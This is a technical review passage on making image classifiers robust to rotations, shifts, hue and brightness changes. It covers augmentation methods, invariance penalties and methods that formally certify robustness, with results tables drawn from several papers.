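In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) used the same network design throughout each data set and changed only the training. They tested residual networks (ResNets), a common convolutional design, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. The test rotated images by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted them by up to about 10% of the image size, filling the empty corners with black. Combining 31 angles with five horizontal and five vertical shifts gave 775 versions of each image. Unlike the German score, the worst-case figures cover all test images, and they count an image as correct only if the network classified all 775 versions correctly.

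The standard training recipe for both data sets includes random crops, so Engstrom and colleagues also trained networks without them. They trained others on random rotations and shifts, either from the tested range or from a wider one (40 degrees and 13%). The last two rows of the table show worst-of-ten training.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, worst of 775 | ImageNet, unchanged | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, worst of 775 |
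|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No random crops | 90.3% | 54.6% | 1.9% | 70.8% | 59.1% | 16.5% |
| Standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| The same, wider range | 88.8% | 91.2% | 61.7% | 66.2% | 67.6% | 33.9% |
| Worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |
| Worst of ten, wider range | 91.0% | 92.1% | 71.2% | 74.6% | 71.4% | 50.2% |

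The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with the first claim. Augmentation raises average-case robustness by 30 points and worst-case robustness by 56. But the augmented network still fails on about four in ten images under at least one transformation in the test grid, even though it trained on the same range of transformations.

Augmentation helped much less on ImageNet. Random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unchanged images by ten points. When the test used shifts alone, worst-case accuracy fell from 60.4% to 45.7%. This is partly because the "standard" network had already trained on shifts through its random crops. Compared with the network trained without crops, augmentation doubled worst-case accuracy. Augmentation also helped more when Engstrom and colleagues first surrounded each ImageNet picture with black, so that no part of it could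 leave the frame. Worst-case accuracy then rose from 15.4% to 28.5%.

The augmented ImageNet network also did slightly worse on unchanged photographs than on randomly transformed ones. This may be because nearly every training image had black edges and unchanged photographs don't. That can't be the full explanation, because the worst-of-ten network also trained on images with black edges and lost no accuracy on unchanged photographs.

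Rotating an image leaves empty corners, which software can fill with black or with a mirror image of the picture. A small experiment on CIFAR-10 shows that a network's robustness to rotation depends partly on which fill it saw in training. A network trained with black corners reached 59.9% worst-case accuracy when tested with black corners, but only 40.6% with mirrored ones. One trained with mirrored corners reached 54.0% on mirrored corners and 41.5% on black ones. Alternating between the two in training gave 57.0% on black corners and 52.6% on mirrored ones. The standard network scored below 10% on both, so most of the learned robustness carries over from one fill to the other, but a substantial part does not.

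The method used to search for rotations and shifts that fool a network affects measured accuracy as much as the training does. For the standard CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 62.7% under a search that follows the gradient of the loss, 20.1% under ten random tries, and 2.8% under a full grid search. Gradient searches work well for pixel changes, but the loss over rotations and shifts has many small peaks where the search gets stuck. The angles that fool a network are also scattered, so testing only the two ends of a range doesn't show that the angles in between are safe.

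### Training on the worst of ten

Worst-of-ten training replaces the single random transformation of ordinary augmentation with a small search. For each image, at each step, the algorithm

1. draws ten transformations at random from the training range;
2. runs the network on all ten transformed copies and computes the loss on each;
3. keeps the copy with the highest loss and discards the other nine;
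4. adjusts the parameters using that copy alone.

With $k$ draws instead of ten, the training algorithm minimises

$$L_k(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t_1,\dots,t_k\sim T}\Big[\max_{j\le k}\ell\big(f_\theta(t_j(x_i)),y_i\big)\Big].$$

For $k=1$ this is the augmentation loss $L_{\text{aug}}$, and as $k$ grows it approaches the worst-case loss $L_{\text{worst}}$.

If the network misclassifies a sign at only one of 31 angles, random augmentation draws that angle about 3% of the time, so 97% of the updates for this sign go to angles that the network already classifies correctly. Drawing ten angles and training on the one with the highest loss raises the chance of training on the bad angle to $1-(30/31)^{10}$, or about 28%. This method therefore trains more often on the failures that a worst-case test would count, though it can still miss a very narrow band of bad angles.

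On ImageNet, worst-of-ten training reached 52.8% worst-case accuracy, 20 points higher than random augmentation, with no loss of accuracy on unchanged photographs. On CIFAR-10 the advantage was ten points. Training took about six times as long, because each update runs the network ten times instead of once but still computes the gradient only once.

Engstrom and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't change training. At test time, the program classifies several randomly transformed copies of each image, rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the most common answer. This majority vote is related to averaging over a group, but it doesn't guarantee invariance because it samples randomly from a limited range. It raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet from 32.9% to 44.5% for the augmented network and from 52.8% to 56.5% for the worst-of-ten network. The best CIFAR-10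 result, 81.5%, combined the vote with worst-of-ten training over the wider range. The wider range helps because an image that an attacker has rotated by 30 degrees may end up at 45 degrees after the program rotates it again.

Voting helps only if the network classifies most of the copies correctly. It lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unchanged images from 92.6% to 80.4%. Voting also multiplies the computation needed for each classification by the number of copies.

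### A penalty for changing the answer

Ordinary augmentation rewards a network for classifying a rotated image correctly, but never compares its outputs on the rotated and the unrotated image. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, add that comparison. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a transformed copy $x'$, one version of their method minimises

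$$\ell\big(f(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,D\big(f(x'),f(x)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how much the two outputs differ and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. The copy $x'$ can be a random one or the worst of ten. A measure that worked well is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for outputs with probabilities $p_c$ and $q_c$ for each category $c$ is

$$D(p,q)=\sum_c p_c\log\frac{p_c}{q_c}.$$

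Suppose a network with two categories assigns the correct one a probability of 0.9 when a stop sign is upright and 0.6 when it is tilted. Both answers are correct, but the penalty is 0.31, so training still pulls the two outputs together. If both probabilities were 0.2, both answers would be wrong but the penalty would be zero, so only the ordinary loss would push the network toward the correct answer.

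Yang and colleagues also prove that this kind of robustness need not cost accuracy. They divide all images that can occur into sets, each containing the versions of one picture that differ only by a small rotation or shift. The proof has three steps:

- If every image in a set has the same correct label (or the same odds for each label), then whatever output is best for one image in the set is best for all of them.
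- A classifier that gives this output throughout each set therefore has the lowest possible ordinary loss.
- Its output does not vary within a set, so its worst-case loss equals its ordinary loss, and no classifier can have a lower worst-case loss either.

If, in addition, every image in each set can occur, then under a mild condition on the loss, every classifier with the lowest ordinary loss is invariant. The argument fails for pixel changes because the sets overlap. An image halfway between a "3" and an "8" can be within the allowed pixel change of both, and there may be no output that suits both.

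The theorem describes the best possible classifier with unlimited data and requires that the sets don't overlap. In practice, the training algorithm has no information about where an image lies within its set. If signs occur at tilts of up to 10 degrees either way, a search has to cover 20 degrees in both directions to reach every version from every other. For a sign already tilted by 10 degrees, that search extends to 30 degrees, which is outside the set. The method therefore trains for somewhat more invariance than the theorem covers.

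Yang and colleagues tested networks with the same grid of 775 transformations, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The table gives averages over five training runs. The last three rows are for architectures designed to handle spatial transformations, also trained with random rotations.

| Training | SVHN, unchanged | SVHN, worst of 775 | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, worst of 775 |
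|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.5% | 18.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 94.0% | 82.6% | 89.9% | 58.3% |
| Random, with penalty | 96.2% | 90.9% | 89.5% | 73.2% |
| Worst of ten | 96.0% | 90.4% | 91.8% | 71.2% |
| Worst of ten, with penalty | 96.1% | 92.7% | 90.4% | 77.5% |
| G-ResNet44 | 95.1% | 84.9% | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| Equivariant transformer network | 95.6% | 84.2% | – | – |
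| Spatial transformer network | 95.6% | 79.3% | – | – |

The rows without a penalty nearly replicate an experiment by Engstrom and colleagues, which gave CIFAR-10 figures of 58.9% for random augmentation and 69.2% for worst-of-ten. Adding the penalty to worst-of-ten training removed about a fifth of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 and a quarter on SVHN. Training with the penalty and a single random copy did at least as well as worst-of-ten training without the penalty, and needed far less computation. Testing on a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered the scores only slightly, so the coarse grid missed few failures.

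Accuracy on unchanged images rose on SVHN and fell on CIFAR-10. The authors connect the rise to house numbers naturally appearing at various tilts, as the second part of their theorem requires. But the first part should also apply to CIFAR-10, since a slightly tilted ship is still a ship. The loss there must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as limited data, networks that fall short of the best classifier, or the wider search. Larger values of $\lambda$ lowered accuracy on unchanged images on both data sets.

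Without random rotations in training, all the specialised architectures did badly, with worst-case scores between 13% and 37% on SVHN. This is unsurprising for G-ResNet44, because its built-in symmetry covers quarter-turns, mirror images and shifts and doesn't directly cover a tilt of 20 degrees. When trained with random rotations, G-ResNet44 scored 13 points higher on CIFAR-10 than the ordinary network did with the same augmentation, so its design or its greater depth (44 layers against 32) helped. Adding the penalty raised the ordinary network's score by about as much. Yang and colleagues didn't combine the penalty with a specialised architecture.

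Their scores are probably a little too high, because they chose $\lambda$ using worst-case accuracy on the test images. However, a wide range of $\lambda$ values beat training without a penalty. An appendix contains still higher CIFAR-10 scores, 83% to 84%, for a system that estimates the rotation and shift and then undoes them. But those runs subtract the estimate from the transformation that the attacker applied, which a real system wouldn't know. When the system had to transform the image it received, the scores fell to between 43% and 45%.

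### Twenty-four transformations, singly and together

Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, in *Beyond Lp Norms*, the Microsoft study of twenty-four physical transformations cited at the outset, extended the experiment well beyond rotation. They trained a separate network on random versions of each transformation and one further network on all of them, and compared these with a baseline that had no augmentation at all, not even crops. For each test image, they tried 50 random settings of a transformation and kept the worst. On a ten-category subset of ImageNet, training with rotation raised worst-case accuracy under rotation from 50% to 82.7%, and the average gain over all twenty-four transformations was 42.6 points. On the full ImageNet, the gains were smaller but still large:

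| Group of transformations | Gain from training on the tested transformation alone | Gain from training on all 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 27.8 points | 21.0 points |
| Random noise | 37.3 points | 38.1 points |
| Blur | 26.7 points | 28.2 points |
| Brightness and contrast | 26.8 points | 22.1 points |
| Weather | 37.7 points | 32.9 points |

In joint training, each image gets one transformation picked at random from the twenty-four, so each transformation is applied to about 4% of the training images. Joint training still keeps roughly nine tenths of the gain from specialised training. Average worst-case accuracy rose from 21.4% to 50.0%, and accuracy on unchanged photographs rose from 68.4% to 71.8%. Learning one of these transformations seems to interfere little with learning another. However, half the photographs still fail under a typical transformation, even though the network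 trained on all twenty-four.

Unlike Engstrom and colleagues, Sehwag and colleagues found that training on a single random transformation per image gave about the same robustness as worst-of-ten training, with a sixth of the computation. The number of transformation parameters explains some of the difference, because a search over angle alone covers a much smaller space than one over angle and two shifts, and random draws cover a small space fairly well. Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation, since the advantage of worst-of-ten training was ten points for rotations and shifts together and about five for rotations alone. On ImageNet, though, the advantage was still 14 points for rotations alone. Sehwag and colleagues ran their comparison on the ten-category subset of ImageNet, where there are far fewer wrong answers to choose from, so their finding may not hold for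 a thousand categories.

### Transforming the features inside a network

All of these methods transform the image before the network receives it. *Feature-level augmentation to improve robustness of deep neural networks to affine transformations* (Sandru, Georgescu and Ionescu, 2022) also transforms feature maps, the grids of responses that each filter produces inside the network. On about half of the training steps, the method picks a random point between two blocks of layers and shifts, rotates or rescales each feature map there independently. Shifts are up to 15 pixels near the input but only 1 pixel in the deepest layers, where one position in a map represents a large part of the image.

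Because each feature map moves independently, the result doesn't correspond to any rotation of the photograph. The responses to an animal's eye and beak might move slightly apart, and the later layers have to learn to handle this change in spacing.

Both the new networks and the baselines were trained with ordinary image augmentation, so the comparison isolates the effect of the extra step. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer changes between one small increment of a transformation and the next, such as from 4 to 5 degrees of rotation. It measures invariance rather than correctness. For a ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories, the flip rate fell from 15.7% to 14.4% for rotation, from 12.9% to 12.0% for shifts and from 22.3% to 21.1% for changes of size. Flip rates fell on all three data sets and for both architectures, and accuracy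 changed by less than half a point. The gains are consistent over five runs but small compared with those from worst-of-ten training or the penalty.

### Hue and saturation

Hue is the position of a colour on a circle, measured in degrees, and saturation is how far the colour is from grey. In *Color-Dependent Prediction Stability of Popular CNN Image Classification Architectures*, Mertens, Yargholi and colleagues (2023) tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They shifted the hue of 50,000 test photographs in 10-degree steps around the full circle, and separately varied the saturation from grey to double strength. They then trained three of the networks further with random changes of hue and saturation, and repeated the test. The hue shifts in training came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. The table shows average accuracy before and after the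 extra training.

| Network | Unchanged | Hue shifts up to 30° | All hue shifts | All saturation changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% → 56.5% | 50.1% → 55.6% | 33.1% → 45.1% | 50.5% → 54.8% |
| VGG16 | 71.6% → 71.4% | 68.1% → 71.1% | 55.2% → 64.4% | 68.8% → 70.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.7% → 70.2% | 66.2% → 69.7% | 54.8% → 62.8% | 66.8% → 69.3% |

For shifts of up to 30 degrees, the extra training removed nearly all of the accuracy loss, and it barely lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs. A substantial loss remained when the test shifts covered the whole circle. About 95% of the training shifts were below 60 degrees, so a test shift of 180 degrees was far stronger than any the networks had trained on.

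The improvement under saturation changes came from the saturation changes in training, not simply from training for longer. Mertens and colleagues also trained the networks for longer with hue changes only, and this barely changed accuracy under saturation changes (from 50.5% to 50.6% for AlexNet).

These results also help explain the high hue scores in the traffic-sign test. Without colour augmentation, ResNet-18 gave the same answer for 91.4% of the photographs it had originally classified correctly, on average, after hue shifts of up to 30 degrees. Augmentation raised this to 97.2%, removing about two thirds of the changed answers. A network can therefore be fairly robust to modest hue shifts even without augmentation. The comparison is loose, because the German traffic-sign scores measure the worst case rather than the average.

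### Where robustness to brightness comes from

A network might be robust to brightness changes even without brightness augmentation, because its training photographs already vary in brightness and its normalisation steps rescale numbers to a standard range.

Whether normalisation helps depends on where the rescaling constants come from. Suppose a change of brightness and contrast turns every value $v$ in an image into $av+b$, with $a>0$. If the program subtracts the image's own mean $m$ and divides by its own standard deviation $s$, the change cancels exactly:

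$$\frac{(av+b)-(am+b)}{as}=\frac{v-m}{s}.$$

A network with this step at its input is invariant to uniform changes of brightness and contrast, except where pixel values hit the upper or lower limit. But ImageNet classifiers usually subtract and divide by the same constants for every image, which doesn't cancel these changes. The batch normalisation layers inside a ResNet don't cancel a change in a single test image either, because they compute their constants from the current batch during training but use fixed, stored ones afterwards.

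The experiment by Sehwag and colleagues supports this. Their baseline ResNet-50 had batch normalisation and ImageNet's natural variety of lighting but no augmentation. Its worst-case accuracy averaged about 34% over the two transformations in the brightness and contrast group, half its accuracy on unchanged photographs. Training on the tested transformation added 27 percentage points. (The paper's text gives the 34% for the ten-category subset, but the group figures match the overall averages only if the two data sets are swapped.) Batch normalisation and natural variation in lighting were therefore not enough to make the model robust over the range tested.

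Natural variation in the training images may be enough to make networks robust to milder changes. In *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu and Shi (2022) laid 27 semi-transparent colours over ImageNet photographs and tested six pretrained networks. A black overlay, which darkens the whole image evenly, lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 85.8% to 82.7%, while a magenta overlay lowered it to 49.3%. Darkening is probably the easier change because it preserves the proportions between red, green and blue. The networks' accuracy on unchanged images is so high that some of the photographs may have come from the training set, so these figures may be somewhat too high. Hu and Shi also report better results for a ResNet-50 without normalisation layers. This is weak evidence against normalisation as the source of robustness, because pretrained networks usually differ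 in other ways too.

*Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods* (Tětková and Hansen, 2023) compared the robustness of explanations for a ResNet-50 trained with a broad augmentation policy and one trained only with crops, flips and erased patches. The explanations were heat maps of the pixels that mattered most to the network's answer. Under changes of brightness, the differences between the two networks were negligible. However, the study's score divides the stability of the heat map by the stability of the network's prediction. If augmentation made both more stable in the same proportion, the score would stay the same, so it can't show whether augmentation made the predictions more robust.

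### The cost in accuracy and computation

The effect of training with transformations on accuracy for unchanged images depends heavily on the training recipe. Random rotations and shifts lowered the accuracy of Engstrom's ImageNet network by ten points, while joint training on twenty-four transformations raised that of Sehwag's network by more than three. Sehwag's baseline, unlike Engstrom's, had no augmentation, so it had more to gain from any added variety. Tětková and Hansen made a cleaner comparison, in which the two training recipes differed only in the broad augmentation policy. The policy raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 79.9% to 80.3% and changed that of two other architectures by a tenth of a point or less.

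Including the unchanged images in training can also prevent the loss of accuracy on them. When Yang and colleagues trained on each original image and the worst of its ten transformed copies, accuracy on unchanged CIFAR-10 images was 93.4%, above the 92.1% of standard training. Worst-case accuracy was 68.1%, three points lower than when they trained on the worst copies alone.

Random augmentation needs little extra computation. Tětková and Hansen's ResNet-50 took 39 hours to train on eight graphics processors with the broad policy and 32 without it, and for the other two architectures the difference was an hour or less. Worst-of-ten training needs much more computation. Yang and colleagues found that increasing the number of draws from ten to twenty helped little further.

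Cho and Chunara (2025) argue in *Dealing with the Evil Twins* that random augmentation, which takes little compute, underperforms because differently transformed copies of the same image pull the parameters in opposite directions. They trained a network on handwritten digits rotated by 45 degrees and then trained it further on digits at another angle. When the two angles were 20 degrees apart, accuracy on the original angle fell only to 96.5%, but when they were 90 degrees apart it fell to 25.2%. As a remedy, they save a copy of the parameters at intervals and average the 80% that have changed most with their saved values.

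The digit experiment exaggerates the problem because it presents one angle after the other, while ordinary augmentation mixes them throughout training. Cho and Chunara report gains on new kinds of images, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs, so their results don't show whether the remedy would also improve worst-case accuracy under the rotations used in training.

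## Proofs that a given network withstands a range of transformations

A search can miss a setting that makes a classifier fail, however finely it samples the range. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, point out that a classifier can be right at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees but wrong somewhere in between. Trying every setting is possible only when there are finitely many, as with shifts by whole pixels.

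A certificate leaves no such gaps, but the practical methods have the opposite weakness. They overestimate what a transformation can do to the scores and therefore fail to certify some images that are in fact robust. For one network and one set of images,

$$\text{share certified}\;\le\;\text{worst-case robustness}\;\le\;\text{share that survives a search}.$$

If the two outer figures are close, the true figure between them is known to within a small margin. If they are far apart, a low certified share may be due to a weak proof method, a fragile network or both.

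### Two pixels and a change of brightness

Take an image of two pixels with values $x_1=0.6$ and $x_2=0.2$, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A linear classifier computes $s=x_1-x_2-0.1$ and answers "stop" if $s$ is positive. Here $s=0.3$. A change of brightness adds the same amount $\beta$ to both pixels and cuts off the result at black and white:

$$x_i'=\min\big(1,\max(0,\,x_i+\beta)\big).$$

For $\beta$ between −0.2 and 0.4, neither pixel reaches a limit, so $\beta$ cancels and the score $s$ stays at 0.3. Below −0.2, the right pixel stays at 0 while the left one keeps falling, and the score of $0.5+\beta$ reaches zero at $\beta=-0.5$. Above 0.4, the left pixel stays at 1 while the right one keeps rising, and the score of $0.7-\beta$ reaches zero at $\beta=0.7$. The answer "stop" therefore holds for exactly $-0.5<\beta<0.7$.

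A real network has too many such kinks to follow one by one, so proof methods use bounds. The crudest method bounds each pixel separately. For $\beta$ between −0.2 and 0.2, the left pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and the right one between 0 and 0.4. The worst combination is 0.4 and 0.4, which gives $s=-0.1$, so the proof fails even though the true score is always 0.3. This combination can't occur, because the left pixel is 0.4 only when $\beta=-0.2$ and the right one only when $\beta=0.2$.

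One remedy is to keep the formula $x_i+\beta$ for each pixel, so that $\beta$ can cancel later. Another is to split the range of $\beta$ and bound $s$ on each part. When $\beta$ is between −0.2 and 0, the left pixel is at least 0.4 and the right one is at most 0.2, so $s$ is at least 0.1. The same bound holds when $\beta$ is between 0 and 0.2, so the two bounds together certify the whole range.

### A layer that computes the transformation

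Semantify-NN, the method of Mohapatra and colleagues, uses both remedies. To certify one image, it

1. places a new layer in front of the network, which takes the transformation's parameters as input, holds the image as fixed constants and outputs the transformed image;
2. chooses a range for the parameters and carries linear upper and lower bounds through the new layer and then through the network;
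3. checks whether the correct category's lead over a wrong one stays above zero for the whole range;
4. repeats this with other ranges to find the widest one that passes.

Existing tools can do the second step because the new layer looks like an ordinary network layer. With $\sigma(v)=\max(v,0)$, an operation that most networks already contain, a brightness change $b$ and a contrast change $c$ turn a pixel $x$ into

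$$\sigma\big((1+c)x+b\big)-\sigma\big((1+c)x+b-1\big).$$

Hue works similarly. Around the colour circle, the red component is full up to 60 degrees, falls linearly to zero at 120, stays at zero until 240 and rises linearly to full at 300. Four terms of the form $\sigma(h-k)$ reproduce this exactly. Saturation and lightness need only a few such terms each.

On the German traffic signs, the certified hue shift for a small fully connected network depended heavily on the quality of the bounds. Bounding every pixel separately certified an average shift of less than 1 degree. Using the hue layer raised this to 46 degrees, and also cutting the range into pieces raised it to 139. A grid search found failures at 143 degrees on average, only 4 degrees above the best certified average. But each test considered only one randomly chosen wrong category per image, and the figures are averages over 200 images,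 so they are a poor guide to the most fragile signs.

Mohapatra and colleagues also trained the same network with matching augmentation, which makes a direct test of the first claim:

| Transformation | Certified, plain training | Search limit, plain training | Certified, with augmentation | Search limit, with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 139° | 143° | 144° | 148° |
| Saturation (scale 0 to 1) | 0.435 | 0.444 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
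| Lightness (scale 0 to 1) | 0.332 | 0.365 | 0.362 | 0.398 |

For hue and saturation, the augmented network's certified figure is higher than the plain network's search limit. If both networks were tested on the same images and wrong categories, this proves an improvement, which searches alone could not do. The improvement is small, between 4% and 9% of the certified range. The plain network already tolerated large hue shifts, which is another reason to doubt that augmentation explains most of the 99.6% for hue in the test by Berghoff and colleagues.

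### Why rotation is harder than brightness

When brightness changes, each pixel's new value depends only on its old one. In a rotation, each position takes its value from a point that moves across the old image as the angle grows. That point travels the width of a pixel every 2.6 degrees at the corner of a 32-by-32 image, and every 0.27 degrees at the corner of a 299-by-299 image. The new value can rise and fall with each pixel the point crosses, so a straight line approximates it poorly. With one set of linear bounds, Mohapatra and colleagues could certify the traffic-sign network for only 0.04 degrees of rotation. They estimate that for digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the range of angles would have to be split into about 40,000 pieces.

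Better bounds alone can't remove the need to split a range of transformations into pieces. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that when their kind of method certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every blend of those images. This is harmless for brightness, because an even blend of a darker and a brighter copy is a copy of medium brightness, as long as no pixel reaches its minimum or maximum value. But an even blend of a "1" leaning left and a "1" leaning right is an X, which a good classifier need not label a "1".

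They solved this by computing the bounds on many small pieces but sharing most of the remaining work between them. This certified the traffic-sign network for 31.5 degrees on average, against a search limit of 33.4. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 was certified for only 10.7 degrees, against a search limit of 30.8, so its true limit is quite uncertain.

### Two lines around every pixel

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, attack the looseness at its source. Their system, DeepG, treats the rotation and the interpolation between old pixels as a single function of the angle, and encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines. The paper works through one pixel of a handwritten digit, for angles $\varphi$ from 0 to 45 degrees, measured in radians:

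1. DeepG samples a few angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The closest line that stays below all five points is $1.07-0.90\varphi$.
2. The line might still rise above the true curve between the samples, so DeepG bounds the overshoot. If the overshoot can't change faster than $L$ per unit of angle, then on an interval of width $w$ it is at most its value at the midpoint plus $Lw/2$. DeepG splits the intervals where this limit is highest until the answer is precise enough. Here it gets 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
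3. It lowers the line by the sum of the two, to $0.97-0.90\varphi$, which lies below the curve at every angle.

The same procedure produces the upper line. A separate tool then propagates the lines for all pixels through the network. All the lines depend on the same $\varphi$, so effects that cancel in the true image can also cancel in the proof. On a CIFAR-10 network with rotations of up to 10 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images, while a method that bounds each pixel separately certified 28.4%. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) narrowed the average gap between the upper and lower bounds for images of digits by about another 40%.

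### Certificates with and without augmentation

Balunović and colleagues also compared training methods, using one network design on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The test allowed shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, including fractions of a pixel. "Pixel-attack training" means training on images with small pixel changes, chosen by a gradient search to cause mistakes. The last two columns count only digits that the network classified correctly when unshifted.

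| Training | Accuracy, unshifted | Survived 100 random shifts | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 48.0% | 12.0% |
| Random shifts | 99.0% | 96.0% | 46.5% |
| Pixel-attack training | 98.9% | 54.5% | 20.2% |
| Pixel-attack training and random shifts | 99.1% | 99.0% | 77.0% |

Augmentation roughly quadrupled the certified share. These bounds still leave a tiny possibility that it did not improve worst-case robustness, since the standard network's true figure could be as high as 48.0% and the augmented network's as low as 46.5%. With pixel-attack training added, the certified share was 77.0%, which is above the standard network's upper bound.

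Pixel-attack training alone did little to protect against shifts. Adding it to augmentation raised the share of images for which the search found no error by only three points, but raised the certified share by more than thirty. Most of the increase in the certified share probably comes from making the network easier to analyse, because a network that reacts less to pixel changes also reacts less to the slack in the bounds. A certified share therefore depends on both the network and the proof method, so comparing certified shares across papers can mislead.

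Networks can also be trained to be easier to certify. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) draw a random angle for each small batch of training images and bound every pixel over a small interval around that angle. They carry these bounds through the network and add the loss on the worst scores the bounds allow to the training loss. Bounding each pixel with a plain interval rather than two lines is loose but fast enough to do at every training step. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, this method certified 65% of the 100 images DeepG had used, the same as DeepG, and accuracy on unchanged images was 80.5%, compared with 71.2% for DeepG.

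Augmentation alone gave no useful guarantee for a network that predicts a car's steering angle. After training with random rotations of up to 2 degrees, the certified range for the steering angle was 180 degrees wide, so the proof excluded nothing. This shows that interval bounds were useless on the augmented network, not that its steering would swing from full left to full right. Yang, Laurel and colleagues reduced the range to 5.4 degrees by training with these bounds.

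### A vote with a guaranteed range

All of these proofs follow the bounds through every layer, which becomes slow and loose in deep networks. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid looking inside the network. In the simplest version, for transformations that combine exactly, the program

1. transforms the image by many random amounts, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$;
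2. classifies every copy and returns the most common answer;
3. computes from the counts a lower limit $p_A$ on the winner's true share of the vote and an upper limit $p_B$ on the runner-up's;
4. guarantees the answer for every further transformation of size up to

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$.

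If rotations combined exactly, $\sigma$ were 10 degrees, and the vote were 90% "stop" and 10% "other", $r$ would be 12.8 degrees. It would be 23.3 degrees for a vote of 99% to 1%, and 2.5 degrees for 60% to 40%. The formula works because tilting the sign by $\gamma$ shifts the whole distribution of random angles by $\gamma$. The old and new distributions overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. In the worst case, the winner's share falls from 90% to $\Phi(1.28-\gamma/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $\gamma$ is 12.8 degrees.

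Engstrom and colleagues' majority vote used no such formula. The formula's guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, because the vote shares come from a sample, and it applies to the vote, not to the underlying network. Computing the guarantee can take up to 10,000 runs of the network per image, according to Yang, Laurel and colleagues.

Rotation is a problem here too, because each rotation of a digital image interpolates pixel values. Rotating an image by 5 degrees and then by 10 therefore gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 15. Fischer and colleagues bound the size of this difference and use a second vote, over copies with random pixel noise, to make the inner classifier insensitive to differences of that size. They certified rotations of up to 30 degrees for half the inputs on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader categories.

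Interpolation also affects what a certificate guarantees in use. A car's camera may receive an image of a sign that is already tilted. Proving that the network's answer stays the same under further rotation doesn't prove that the upright sign would get that answer, because interpolation prevents rotating the image back from restoring the original. When applied to rotation, Semantify-NN and DeepG therefore give a score for a test set but no guarantee for the next image that arrives. One version of the method by Fischer and colleagues provides that guarantee by bounding all the originals that could have produced the received image, but this requires considerable computation.

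*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2020) uses different methods for different transformations. When two changes in a row are exactly equivalent to a single change of the same kind, as with brightness if pixel values don't hit a limit, the vote is taken over copies of the image transformed with different settings. For rotation and scaling, the method covers the range with closely spaced settings. At each setting, a vote over noisy copies certifies all pixel changes up to a certain size, which is large enough to include the settings in between. This certified 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees. An ordinary network scored 65.4% under attack, so the voting system is provably more robust, although the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the vote and how much to the training.

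### How far the proofs reach

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, replaced DeepG's slow steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. The work comes from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, which want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Certifying a digit for rotations of up to 30 degrees took 0.4 seconds instead of 211. The table compares their results with those of Yang, Laurel and colleagues. Its percentages are out of all test images, unlike DeepG's original percentages.

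| Method | Data set | Rotation | Accuracy, unchanged | Certified | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | MNIST | ±30° | 98% | 98% | 100 |
| Yang, Laurel and colleagues | MNIST | ±30° | 99.1% | 94.2% | 10,000 |
| Cohen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 74% | 65% | 100 |
| Yang, Laurel and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 80.5% | 63.2% | 10,000 |
| Cohen and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | ±5° | 59% | 18% | 100 |
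| Yang, Laurel and colleagues | Tiny ImageNet | ±5° | 32.2% | 17.4% | 10,000 |

The problem is close to solved for digits, where Cohen and colleagues certified every digit the network classified correctly. Tiny ImageNet is much harder. The pretrained network they tested on it had no geometric training, and fewer than a third of the photographs it classified correctly were certified for 5 degrees of rotation. The certified accuracy of 18% comes from only 100 images, so it could easily be off by eight points.

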